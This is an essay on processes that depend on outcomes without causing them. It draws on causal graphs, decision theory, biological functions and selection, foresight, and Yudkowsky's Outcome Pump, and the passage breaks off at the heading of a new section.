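# Processes that depend on their outcomes without causing them, and how they differ from causal optimisers

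## Two directions of dependence between a process and an outcome

An optimiser, in the ordinary sense, brings outcomes about. When a chess player chooses a move, for example, the move causally influences the result of the game, since changing the move from outside would change the result, or at least its probability. But dependence also runs in the other direction. The player picked this move because of where it leads, and would probably have picked another if this one had led to the player being checkmated. We can call this outcome dependence, meaning that the process would be, or would probably be, different if the outcome, or what leads to it, were different.

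Both directions of dependence are present in a chess player, but a process can also depend on an outcome it does not influence. The question of whether such a process could still count as an optimiser or an agent has no founding text or settled name. The relevant work is scattered across decision theory, statistics, the mathematical study of cause and effect, and the philosophy of teleology, which studies explanation by purpose. "Process" here means whatever produces the behaviour in question, whether a device, an animal, a decision procedure or a whole history of events.

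A commuter takes an umbrella at eight o'clock and arrives at work dry at half past. We ordinarily say that he took it to stay dry. This is puzzling because we are explaining his action by something that had not yet happened when he took the umbrella.

Jenkins and Nolan (2008), in *Backwards explanation*, argue that people very often explain earlier events by later ones. Someone tidies a flat because a brother is visiting tomorrow; a volcano smokes because an eruption is coming. They argue that a speaker can explain the tidying by the visit without knowing which earlier fact led to it. This is their answer to the objection that the real explanation is something earlier, such as a belief about the visit. Perhaps the tidier has forgotten the brother, and a partner who remembers him asked for the flat to be cleaned. The habit of explaining earlier events by later ones also seems robust. In *People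 cite future events as explanation*, 70 adults read four folk tales and chose which events explained which others. Rewording the tales to stress earlier causes or later intentions did not change the choices.

Fry (2015), in *Backwards Explanation and Unification*, objects that backwards explanations are brittle, because they fail if the future event does not occur. Suppose the brother misses his train. The flat is just as tidy, and no visit took place that could explain it. (Fry still allows backwards explanations for certain systems.)

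Brittleness of this kind is close to something an experiment could test, by changing the later event and seeing whether the earlier one changes too. Real backward causation, in which an effect comes before its cause, would have to pass this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) traces the best-known objection, the "bilking argument", to Max Black in 1956. If a later event A supposedly causes an earlier event B, someone could wait until B has happened and then prevent A. Philosophers still dispute how much this proves, since A-type events might cause B-type events whenever nobody interferes. The commuter's umbrella can be explained without backward causation. If a passing bus drenches him at twenty past eight, he has still taken the umbrella. If he discovers at breakfast that it is full of holes, he leaves it at home. His behaviour varies with how well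 the umbrella keeps off rain, but not with whether he in fact ends up dry.

That moves the explanation into the commuter's expectations, which some philosophers distrust. Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, complains that accounts which trace purpose to a designer's intentions move the whole mystery into those intentions and then take them for granted. The complaint is fair, because such accounts tell us little about intention, but it does not by itself require backward causation from half past eight to eight.

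### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), such an arrow implies that changing X from outside can still change Y when all the other variables are fixed at suitable values. A common cause is a variable with arrows to two others, neither of which affects the other.

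In an invented record of 1,000 days, air pressure is low on half the days and high on the other half. When it is low, rain follows 80% of the time and a weather forecaster predicts rain 90% of the time. When it is high, rain follows 20% of the time and she predicts it 10% of the time. Nothing else connects her forecasts with the weather, so the causal graph has only two arrows, from pressure to forecast and from pressure to rain.

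| | Days she forecasts rain | Rain on those days | Days she forecasts dry weather | Rain on those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 450 | 360 | 50 | 40 |
| High pressure | 50 | 10 | 450 | 90 |
| Total | 500 | 370 | 500 | 130 |

Conditioning on something means considering only the cases in which it is true and recomputing the probabilities. It rained on 370 of the 500 days with a forecast of rain, so P(rain | forecast rain) = 0.74. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is 0.26. The forecast is therefore useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

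Intervening on the forecast gives a different result from conditioning on it. Suppose the station manager orders the forecaster to announce rain every day, whatever her instruments show. The order overrides the usual causes of the forecast, which in the graph means deleting the arrow from pressure to forecast. It still rains on 500 days out of 1,000. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(rain | do(forecast = rain)) = 0.5, and ordering dry forecasts also gives 0.5. The gap was 48 percentage points under conditioning but is zero under intervention, because her forecasts have no causal influence on the rain.

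The whole gap came from the pressure. On low-pressure days alone, rain follows 80% of the time after either forecast (360 of 450, and 40 of 50). Hans Reichenbach turned this pattern into a general principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out: if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once one accounts for that cause.

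The forecaster had predicted rain on 74% of the days when it rained and 26% of the days when it stayed dry, but her forecast does not respond to the rain itself. If someone seeded the clouds each afternoon and made it rain every day, her morning forecasts would still be evenly split between rain and dry. If someone instead forced the pressure down every day, she would forecast rain 90% of the time, and it would rain on 80% of days. Her forecast depends on what leads to the rain, so the definition of outcome dependence has to include the clause about what leads to the outcome.

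### Four things "depends on the outcome" can mean

Statistical association is the weakest form of dependence. A process depends on its outcome in this sense if learning the outcome changes the probability of what the process did. Association is symmetrical, so a process that influences an outcome is ordinarily also dependent on it in this sense. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. In a large enough sample of pipes, the blocked ones will contain such rocks more often than the others do, so the rock and the blockage are associated. Yet the rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. If association were enough, every cause would depend on its effects, and dependence could not be used to identify anything that resembles a purpose.

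Correlation can also arise from selection, without influence or a common cause. Price and Wharton (2025), in *Taming Entanglement*, call this the "third option" and illustrate it with two fair coins, one tossed by Alice and one by Bob. If we discard every trial in which both land tails, three equally likely results remain, and Alice's coin shows heads in two thirds of them instead of half. The same is true of Bob's. The coins are now also correlated, because if Alice's shows tails, Bob's must show heads. If we keep only the trials with two heads, Alice's coin always matches the selected outcome, although the selection had no effect on how it landed.

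According to Price and Wharton, whether a coin in the surviving records depends on the ending is determined by when the selection happens. They imagine a college that admits students for brains or for athletic talent, and a student, Holly, who is clever but not athletic. Among the admitted, people who are not clever are athletic. But if Holly had been less clever, she would not have been more athletic; she would have been turned down. Discarding cases afterwards changes which records survive, but not how any individual history would have gone. Price and Wharton then give Holly a fairy godmother who guarantees her admission one way or another. Now, if she had lacked one talent, she would have had the other. A constraint that holds beforehand supports claims about what would have happened, which sorting afterwards does not. Price and Wharton apply this to physics, proposing that the correlations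 between entangled particles come from the constraining kind of selection, with the experimenter's preparation of the initial state playing the godmother's role.

A more demanding sense concerns how a process responds to a change in what its actions lead to. The umbrella with holes tested this. Kenton and colleagues use it to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will set a new price, and a mouse that learns the cheese has moved will turn the other way. The mouse responds to the link between turning and getting cheese, which can change before the mouse wins or loses any particular piece. This responsiveness requires causal influence, since a process whose actions lead to nothing has no such link to respond to. The forecaster lacks this responsiveness with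 respect to rain because forecasts don't affect whether it rains.

Things that share a computation can also depend on each other. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048, will both display 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, say that the two "subjunctively depend" on the same function, and they distinguish this from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

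Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculators' agreement doesn't require a common physical cause, such as arithmetic lessons or a shared factory, to play the role that air pressure plays in the weather forecaster example. Humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently and built their calculators at opposite ends of the universe, and the two displays would still agree. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by trying to draw the causal graph. If the only link between the calculators is a correlation between their physical states, then knowing those states should make the outputs independent. But someone who knows the states and has not yet done the sum can still learn what one calculator shows by looking at the other. The proposed fix is to add a parent node for the abstract logical fact, with an arrow to every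 device that computes it.

Whether that node counts as a cause depends on what one means by intervening. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider two agents running identical source code. If one changes the compiled program inside only one agent, the other does not change, so the code is an ordinary common cause. If one changes how the code compiles in all cases, both agents change. They call these the physical and logical notions of causality. Much of the difficulty of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the chooser's decision, comes from the choice between these notions. The logical notion can require reasoning from an impossibility, such as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this.

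### Influence and dependence as separate questions

A process can influence an outcome, depend on it, do both, or do neither. All four combinations occur when influence means physical causal influence and dependence requires more than association.

| | The process influences the outcome | The process does not influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The process depends on the outcome** | A mouse seeking cheese | A weather forecaster and tomorrow's rain |
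| **The process does not depend on the outcome** | A rock that happens to block a pipe | A coin tossed in Lisbon and tomorrow's rain in Oslo |

A case's row depends on whether the process would have been different if the outcome, or whatever leads to it apart from the process, had been changed. Its column depends on whether the outcome changes when the process is set from outside.

Each entry describes a pair of a process and an outcome, so the same process can sit in different cells for different outcomes. The forecaster has no influence on the rain, but she strongly influences how many people take umbrellas. She also influences whether her forecasts are right, and presumably chooses them with that in mind, so she is in the mouse's cell for her own accuracy, as a causal optimiser. A process that skilfully tracks an outcome it doesn't affect may likewise be optimising something related that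 it does affect, so its skill doesn't show that it is optimising without causation.

Processes that depend on their outcomes without causing them belong in the upper right-hand cell, where the relation is called acausal dependence. Many examples are ordinary. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe who copies down whatever a calculator in Paris displays. Her note depends on the display but doesn't affect it. Photographs and thermometer readings also depend on what they record without affecting it. People aren't tempted to call a photograph an optimiser of the scene it shows, but they are tempted to call a process an optimiser when its outcome lies in the future, or when something seems to have arranged the process for the sake of the outcome.

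Calling the forecast "acausal" means only that it does not cause the rain. The forecast still has causes, including the air pressure, the instruments and the forecaster's training. Similarly, Alice's coin landed as it did because of how she threw it, whichever trials somebody later struck out, and each calculator's circuits produce its answer. Nor does the term imply that the future affects the present.

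## How ordinary processes come to depend on outcomes: past selection and foresight

Purposeful behaviour can depend on its outcome without being caused by it, even though this is where the future seems most plainly to affect the present. When a fox digs under a fence and then eats a hen, we explain the digging by the meal, which comes later. But something that happened earlier, to the fox's ancestors or in its own brain, can make its digging depend on what digging leads to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr listed the apparent need for backward causation among four reasons why talk of purpose remains controversial in biology.

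### Behaviour that happens because a goal requires it

Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) attacked behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained what animals and people do through stimuli and responses. Taylor contrasted behaviourist laws with teleological laws, which mention a goal. Under a teleological law, a piece of behaviour occurs because the goal requires it in that situation. A fox digs because, given this fence and this soil, it has to dig to get a meal. One result is special, and the behaviour varies so as to reach it. Newton's law of inertia has no such special result, since a body left alone keeps moving in whatever direction it was already going.

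Jonathan Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, restates the idea more exactly. An animal has an "instrumental property" if, given its build and surroundings, it will reach the goal G shortly after doing A, provided it does A soon. He abbreviates this to "the animal is A/G". A teleological explanation then needs a reliable generalisation that, for any action a, the animal does a whenever it is a/G and physically able to do a. If the goal is eating, the animal kills when killing would lead to eating and climbs when climbing would.

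An instrumental property is a fact about the present, even though its definition mentions a later meal. It consists of such things as the softness of the soil, the position of the henhouse and the strength of the fox's paws. If the farmer shoots the fox halfway under the fence, there is no meal, but the fox was still in a position where digging would have led to one. Taylor's explanation therefore still holds when the goal is not reached, so it avoids Fry's objection that a visit that never took place cannot explain the tidy flat.

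The generalisation is too strong for real animals. A fox downhill of an unguarded henhouse that it can neither see nor smell is walk-uphill/eat, but it walks straight past. A workable law has to mention both the animal's situation and what the animal registers about it. The law also doesn't explain why it holds. Some mechanism must make foxes dig where digging works, and two foxes could obey the same law for different reasons, one by inherited habit and the other by working out where to dig.

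### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that we can explain why a thing is there by what it does. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) places his formula at the centre of most later work. It says that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of the heart being there. Hearts also thump, but the noise is not why animals have them. The first condition separates functions from lucky benefits, such as a nose holding up glasses, which is not why people have noses.

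Earlier philosophers, including Carl Hempel, wanted an explanation to cite laws and circumstances that together imply the thing explained or make it highly probable. Functional explanations did badly by this standard, since nobody can deduce that hearts exist from the fact that hearts pump blood. As Godfrey-Smith explains, Wright required an explanation only to rule out some alternatives or make them less likely. For Wright, which alternatives matter depends on who is asking.

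The word "because" in the first clause is consistent with causation running forwards, even though a heart has to exist before it can pump. A particular heart exists this afternoon partly because it pumped this morning. Had it stopped, the animal would have died and the heart would have decayed. The earlier pumping explains the heart's later presence.

Christopher Boorse answered Wright in 1976 with a series of counterexamples. In one, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical. Any scientist who tries to seal it breathes the fumes and passes out. So the leak is still there because it gives off fumes, and the fumes are a consequence of the leak. Both of Wright's clauses hold, so the leak's function would be to give off fumes, which hardly anyone would accept. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger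 one. The stream would wash the small rock away if the large one did not pin it down, so on Wright's formula the small rock's function is to hold up the large one.

Boorse's example shows that a thing can persist because of its own past effects and still have no purpose. If the hose had carried ordinary air, the first scientist would have quickly sealed the leak. The leak at noon therefore depends on what it did at eleven, which makes it different from the rock that happens to block a pipe.

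The leak has no history of improvement. The fumes did not cause the hole, and the hole did not win out over competing holes. If the next scientist wears a gas mask, she will mend the hose, and later leaks will be no better at overcoming people in gas masks.

Some philosophers keep Wright's loop but add a condition. On organisational accounts, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a complex system that in turn maintains the part. The heart qualifies because the blood it pumps sustains the body and also feeds the heart. The leak has a loop too, through the fallen scientists, but it is hard to find a complex system that the loop maintains. Many function statements do not explain why a thing is there. Robert Cummins analysed functions as contributions to what a larger system can do, so a physiologist can say what the sheath around a nerve fibre contributes to fast signalling without saying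 where the sheath came from. Only Wright's sense of function involves outcome dependence. Godfrey-Smith accepts both Wright's sense and Cummins's, and wants to keep them distinct.

### Selection by past effects

Ruth Millikan's revision, as Godfrey-Smith describes it, restricts functions to things in lineages, where later members are copies of earlier ones. The function of a heart is, very roughly, whatever earlier hearts did that explains, through a process of selection, why there are hearts now. The leak and the small rock have no ancestors, so they have no functions. Philosophers call this a selected-effects account.

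The philosopher Justin Garson uses zebras to illustrate how past selection can explain a trait by its effects. On the leading theory, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Tsetse flies dislike landing on striped surfaces, though nobody fully understands why. The puzzle is how an effect of the stripes could explain the stripes. Garson's answer is that stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and this is part of why some zebras are striped today.

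In an invented example, a herd has 1,000 foals, half striped and half plain, and foals inherit their coats. Flies carry a disease that kills more of the plain foals, so 80% of striped foals survive to breed, compared with 60% of plain ones. This leaves 400 striped parents and 300 plain ones. If all parents breed equally well, 57% of the next generation is striped. The ratio of striped to plain grows by a third each generation, so after ten generations about 95% of foals are born striped. Without the flies, and if coats made no other difference, the share would have stayed at 50%.

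| Share of foals born striped | Flies will be present in their lifetime | Flies will be absent in their lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| **Flies present for the ten previous generations** | 95% | 95% |
| **Flies absent for the ten previous generations** | 50% | 50% |

The share of foals born with stripes differs between the table's rows but not between its columns. If someone exterminates the flies the night before the foals are born, 95% of the foals will still have stripes, even though those stripes will never deter a fly. If someone had exterminated the flies ten generations earlier, only half the foals would have stripes. A foal's stripes therefore depend on whether stripes kept flies away from earlier zebras.

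This also explains how a part can have a function that it never performs. Garson distinguishes having a function, which depends on a trait's history, from being able to perform it, which depends on the trait's present condition. A heart too malformed to beat still has the function of pumping because other hearts pumped. Functions therefore cannot depend on the actual future, since this heart will never pump.

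The history that determines a trait's function may be fairly recent. Feathers, for example, may have spread at first because they attracted mates, then lasted because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped them fly. Godfrey-Smith ties functions to the effects that have maintained a trait during recent selection, so the function of a feather can change while the feather stays. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter instead define functions by a trait's present propensity to succeed under selection. This account is forward-looking, but it doesn't depend on what actually happens later, because a trait could have the propensity now and still fail after a meteorite impact.

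William Harvey discovered what the heart does in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so critics have asked how selection could be part of what "function" means. Garson, following Millikan, replies that the theory defines function in the way that "water is H2O" defines water, and so does not describe what Harvey had in mind. The dispute matters little for outcome dependence, since the hearts Harvey dissected were there partly because earlier hearts had pumped, whatever he meant by "function".

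### Filtering and copying

It is not obvious how selection differs from deleting records afterwards. When Price and Wharton discarded the trials in which two coins landed tails, they changed which tosses remained on the list but not how any coin fell. The flies seem to do the same, since they removed plain foals from the herd but never turned a plain foal into a striped one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute on this point. Elliott Sober treated natural selection as a filter on variations that arise independently, whereas Karen Neander argued that it also has a creative role.

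Selection with copying changes which animals are born next, because the survivors become the parents, whereas discarding coin tosses has no such effect on the next toss. Suppose that a better coat needs two mutations, and that each occurs independently in one foal in a thousand. One foal in a million then has both. If the first mutation is useful by itself, and selection spreads it to nearly the whole herd, about one foal in a thousand has both. Selection has then made foals with the better coat about a thousand times more common at birth, before any fly can bite them.

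Requiring functions to arise through copying excludes those that arise through learning. Godfrey-Smith mentions Fred Dretske's account, in which a brain comes to use an inner state to control a movement because the state indicates an external condition. That state does not descend from earlier states that did the same job. Garson therefore allows functions to come from differential retention as well as differential reproduction. For example, an infant tries several cries and keeps a piercing one because it brings its father more reliably. On Garson's view, the cry now has the function of attracting the father, even though cries do not reproduce.

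Critics replied with the example of stones on a beach, where soft stones wear away faster than hard ones until only the hard ones are left. Hardness has been "retained", yet nobody thinks that a stone which crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson at first answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, and that stones eroding separately do not form one. Karen Neander then imagined a pile of stones that grind each other down, and Brandon Conley imagined stones in a rock tumbler, where each one knocks against many others. Garson points out that returning to the older theory, which requires strict copying, would not get rid of such problem cases. That theory has trouble with clay crystals, which can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and with an imaginary machine that happens to duplicate its smoothest ball bearings.

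These examples make it hard to say which selection processes create functions, but they are less of a problem for the question of dependence. The stones on the beach are hard because softer ones eroded, so the collection depends on earlier outcomes, though only in a weak sense. The erosion of softer stones did not make any individual stone hard, since each was as hard before the first wave as it is now. The infant, by contrast, makes this particular sound at this moment because similar sounds worked before.

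A good fit between a process and a useful result does not show that either kind of selection took place. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the biologist Richard Levins's work on fruit flies. Heat speeds up the flies' development and makes the adults smaller, which seems to be an unavoidable result of their metabolism. Large flies resist drying out better than small ones. In the Middle East the hot places are also humid, so flies grow small where that is safe and large where the air is dry. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same metabolism makes flies small where they need to be large. In both regions body size responds to temperature and not to the danger of drying out, so the good fit in the Middle East is a coincidence.

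### Explanations without a mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended explanations by consequences in social theory, where nobody had a mechanism as good as natural selection. He read Karl Marx as holding that a society has a certain economic structure because that structure promotes the growth of its productive power. Cohen thought such explanations rest on consequence laws, which have the form "if e would bring about f, then e happens", whereas ordinary laws have the form "if e happens, f follows". The fact that e would bring about f explains e, and this fact holds before e happens. Consequence laws resemble Taylor's laws, but they apply to societies instead of animals.

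Cohen thought that one could have good grounds for believing a consequence law without knowing how it works. Before Darwin, people could see that the parts of animals suited their way of life, and could reasonably believe that this explained why animals had those parts, although they had no correct account of how. The social theorist Jon Elster disagreed. He accepted functional explanation in biology, where natural selection supplies the mechanism, and did not object to it where competition eliminates firms in a similar way. He argued that functional explanations elsewhere in social science usually lacked a mechanism and remained speculation.

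In an imaginary city, every bakery opens at five in the morning, which is the most profitable time to open. The consequence law holds in this city. The bakers may have worked out when their customers wake. They may instead have chosen their hours at random, and the late openers went bankrupt. Or a fire regulation may require ovens to be lit by four, which happens to result in a profitable opening time. If the customers start getting up at seven, bakers who calculate will change their hours within a week. If bankruptcies set the hours, they will shift only after some bakeries have closed, and only if somebody has by chance tried opening later, while hours set by the fire regulation will stay the same.

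So the pattern alone does not establish that the hours depend on the profit, and Elster was right to want more evidence. But he asked for more than is needed to show the dependence. Someone who changed when customers woke up, and saw the bakeries change their hours to match, would have evidence that the hours depend on profit without knowing whether bakers had worked out the profitable hours or unprofitable bakeries had gone bankrupt. Historians can rarely run such experiments, which is much of the reason knowledge of mechanisms is valuable. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's own view of explanation, which relies on mechanisms, vindicates functional explanation better than Cohen's reliance on laws. If so, Elster's demand rules out less than he thought.

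### Foresight as "time travel"

Unlike selection through bankruptcy, calculation lets bakers respond to an outcome that has never happened to any baker. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, describes this ability with the slogan "agency is time travel". An agent chooses an action by modelling the consequences of its options, so in a sense the consequence causes the action, even though the action happens first.

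The slogan is appealing partly because of the order in which people plan. The commuter of the previous section starts by thinking of arriving dry at half past eight. He asks what would keep him dry, thinks of an umbrella, asks what would put an umbrella in his hand at the bus stop, and reaches for the stand by the door. His reasoning runs from effects to causes, the reverse of the order in which the events will happen. But each step of the reasoning still happens after the one before it, in his brain at eight o'clock.

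Garrabrant proposed replacing the apparent loop, in which an action and its consequences cause each other, with a causal chain of three steps. An abstract model of the consequences comes first, then the action, then the physical consequences. He was not claiming that signals arrive from the future. He hoped to treat Newcomb's problem in a similar way, with an abstract model of the chooser's action coming before the predictor fills the boxes.

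The earlier weather record shows how much the model contributes. Suppose that the commuter reads the forecast every morning and that the umbrella always keeps him dry. If he rates the nuisance of carrying it at 3 and that of getting wet at 10, he should carry it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.3. The probability is 0.74 after a forecast of rain and 0.26 after a dry forecast, so he carries the umbrella only on the 500 days when the forecaster predicts rain. On 130 of those days it stays dry and he did not need it. On another 130 days it rains after a dry forecast and he gets wet.

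He therefore carries the umbrella far more often on wet days than on dry ones, as if he were responding to the afternoon's weather. But when the forecast is rain, he carries it on all 370 days that turn out wet and all 130 that turn out dry. Given the forecast, the actual weather makes no difference to whether he carries it. If someone replaced the forecasts with random ones, he would carry the umbrella at random too.

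Garrabrant acknowledged that the repair is hard to put into a causal graph. In Pearl's graphs, a summary depends on the detailed facts it summarises. Whether the commuter is "dry" is a function of the exact state of his clothes, so the arrow runs from the detailed state to the summary. But Garrabrant needs a summary that comes before the action. One could draw two copies of the summary, one before the action and one after the physical outcome, but he saw nothing in the mathematics to prevent someone from swapping them.

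We can tell the copies apart fairly easily when the commuter is fallible. If someone drenches him at twenty past eight, the later variable changes but his earlier expectation of being dry does not. The two are different variables that usually agree. With a perfect predictor, however, prediction and outcome never disagree, so nothing in the record separates them.

### When the goal never comes about

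Mistaken expectations are the clearest objection to taking the slogan literally. Suppose an automatic trading program buys a share because it predicts that the price will rise, but the price falls. The fall cannot explain the purchase, and neither can the rise, because it never happened. Traders lose money on such purchases, which they would not do if they could act on the actual future.

Sometimes the object of the behaviour does not exist. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed that goal-directed behaviour, in animals and machines, is "purpose controlled by feed-back", in which signals about the distance from a goal correct the behaviour. Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that this account does not allow for a missing goal-object. A cat can crouch for an hour at a mousehole with no mouse behind it. It is waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals and no distance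 to a mouse that could be reduced.

The missing mouse is an even worse problem for explaining the cat's behaviour by the future itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on backward causation, a future event can cause something now only if the future is as real as the present and the past. Many philosophers accept that it is, but even then the capture of the mouse can't cause the cat to crouch at the hole, because the capture never happens. An earlier cause can explain the crouching instead. The cat may expect a mouse because of a smell, or it may crouch at holes because it has caught mice that way before. Both explanations work equally well whether the hole is occupied or empty.

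Feedback provides an objection to talk of influence from the future. Two identical rooms are at 10 °C on a freezing night, each with its thermostat set to 20 °C. In the first, the window is shut and the radiator is strong enough to bring the room to 20 °C. In the second, the window is open and the room will never get above 14 °C. At the start of the evening, both thermostats switch the heating on and keep it on. They behave the same way even though the outcomes differ, so the outcome cannot be what makes them behave that way.

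In a simple thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as its temperature changes, opening or closing an electrical contact. Whether the heating is on depends only on the current difference between the strip's temperature and the setting. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a cold room, the heating switches off, even though heating would bring the room to the set temperature. A thermostat therefore breaks the simple form of Taylor's law whenever its reading is wrong, much as the fox does when it misses the henhouse.

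Over a longer evening, the thermostats do start to behave differently. The one in the closed room begins switching on and off at about 20, while the other never switches off. Each responds to a temperature that its own earlier switching helped to produce. Their behaviour therefore depends on earlier outcomes, as it does with selection, but over minutes instead of generations, and this requires no foresight. Choosing the setting of 20 did require foresight, because somebody picked it to keep the room warm.

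Defenders of the slogan reply that a person making a decision has no access to the future except through her own idea of it, so from the inside only the imagined future can matter. They also point out that her idea of the future has to take account of what she will do. A woman who sees a ball flying at her face may predict that it will hit her, raise a hand because of this, and so make the prediction false. She needs a prediction that stays true once she has acted on it, such as that she will catch the ball. On this description, planning is a search for a prediction and an action that fit each other. A simpler description of the same decision is that she considers what would happen if she stood still, ducked or raised a hand, and picks the action whose result she likes best. In both descriptions she finishes planning before the ball arrives, and she may still drop it.

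Under a suggested rewording, agents are a mechanism by which "possible futures can influence their own logical pasts". This meets some of the objections. The word "possible" covers the trading loss and the missing mouse, because a future that never happens can still have been possible. A "logical past" is whatever comes earlier in the order of reasoning, regardless of when it occurs. But "influence" is still misleading, because a possible future in which the cat catches a mouse has no effects. The effects come from the cat's expectation of that future, which is an ordinary state of the cat.

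### Whether a model of an agent is itself an agent

If an agent is defined as something through which the future influences the past, then arguably even a purely factual model of a world with agents in it counts as an agent. The agents in that world choose their actions by simulating possible futures. An accurate description of the world includes those actions, so the model's current output depends on information that came from simulated futures. The same argument applies to language models, which learn from text that agents wrote with consequences in mind.

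A newspaper columnist who copies out a grandmaster's moves produces a text that depends on where the moves lead. If the bishop's move would have lost the queen, the grandmaster would have seen it and played something else, and the column would be different. The columnist passes on a dependence that comes from the grandmaster's foresight, just as a scribe who copies a calculator's display passes on one that comes from the calculator.

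The last step fails because the columnist's text doesn't depend on the consequences of *printing* the moves. Suppose that a reader will burn down the newspaper's offices if the word "bishop" appears in Tuesday's edition, and that nobody at the paper knows this. The grandmaster would still move his bishop, and the columnist would still print the word. If the columnist did know and left the word out, she would be using her own foresight, whereas a photocopier in her place would still print it. Kenton and colleagues' test concerns the effects of a system's *own* actions, so under it the grandmaster is an agent in the game but a photocopy of his moves is not.

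A very simple model can also be accurate. A table with two lines, "forecast of rain: umbrella" and "dry forecast: no umbrella", predicts the commuter correctly on all 1,000 days, although it contains nothing about getting wet. The table fails when the commuter finds holes in his umbrella and leaves it at home. To stay accurate through changes like this, a model has to include some account of what umbrellas do for him. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the commuter might weigh the consequences just as he does.

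A model that correctly predicts an agent in many altered circumstances may have to reproduce how the agent chooses. If someone then carries out the model's output, the result may be hard to distinguish from the agent's own behaviour. But the model need not evaluate the consequences of publishing its prediction, even when it simulates a commuter weighing the consequences of carrying an umbrella.

### What stands in for the future outcome

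In past selection and foresight, different things stand in for the future outcome. The foal's stripes depend on earlier outcomes, in other zebras, of the same type as the one they may bring about. The commuter's behaviour depends on a representation of an outcome that may never have happened before. The infant's piercing cry depends at first on earlier outcomes, but as the infant grows, it may also come to expect its father. In all three cases, changing only the future outcome would not change the stripes or behaviour that came before it.

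Behaviour often matches outcomes that have not happened yet because the two share a common cause, as the forecaster's prediction and the rain do. Flies that stay in a region for many generations lead to striped foals, and also make stripes useful to those foals. The properties of umbrellas lead the commuter to expect that one will keep him dry, and later they do keep him dry. When the connection to the common cause fails, because the flies have gone or the umbrella has a hole he has not noticed, the behaviour continues for a while without its outcome.

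The forecaster, however, cannot affect the rain, whereas stripes deter flies and umbrellas keep people dry. Selection spread the stripes because earlier stripes deterred flies, and the commuter chose his umbrella because he expected it to keep him dry. In both cases, the dependence on outcomes therefore comes from causal influence on them, either by earlier members of the same lineage or by the action under consideration.

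## The Outcome Pump: selecting histories by how they end

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It has sensors, a tiny time machine and a setting for the outcome its owner wants, and it resets time unless that outcome occurs. The device needs neither the ancestors that gave zebras their stripes nor the foresight that led the commuter to take his umbrella.

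The owner might point the sensors at a coin, set the pump to heads and toss. If the coin lands tails, the machine resets time and the toss happens again, so the owner only ever sees heads. (The coin has to be able to land differently the second time, or the pump would repeat the same toss forever.)

According to the physicists in Yudkowsky's story, a future containing a reset is inconsistent and so never happens. On their account, there is one toss and it lands heads, rather than a string of failed tosses that the owner has forgotten. This resembles what would happen in a universe that allows only self-consistent histories.

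### The prior and the condition

Let a history h be everything that happens between the moment the owner switches on the pump and the moment the sensors check the result. Its prior probability, P(h), is the probability it would have had without a pump. Let O be the set of histories in which the outcome occurs. With a pump that never breaks, each history in O has the probability

P(h | O) = P(h) / P(O),

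and every other history has probability zero. This is conditioning, as in the weather record, but applied to what happens and not just to which records someone reads. For the coin, P(O) is one half, so the pump doubles the probability of heads.

The formula combines a prior with a condition supplied by the owner. The prior comes from the way coins fall and gas pipes leak, so nobody has to enter it into the device. To select for heads, the pump only has to detect heads when it comes up. It contains no model of coins or list of possible plans, and it does not search for a way to get heads.

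The pump divides the probability of every successful history by the same number, P(O). If one way of getting the outcome was four times as likely as another without the pump, it is still four times as likely with it.

Yudkowsky also lets the owner give each result its own probability of a reset. A history's new probability is then proportional to P(h) times the chance that it avoids a reset. In his example, heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, which changes the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

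He suggests that the owner of a mysterious machine that pays out money could get as much as possible, without knowing the maximum, by setting a lower chance of a reset for larger payments. His sample figures are a 99.999999% chance of a reset for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which make a $100 history ten times as likely to escape a reset as a $10 one. But if the machine would ordinarily pay $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the pump still yields $10 a hundred times as often. To make $100 the usual result, the owner has to make it more than a thousand times as likely as $10 to escape a reset.

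### The burning building

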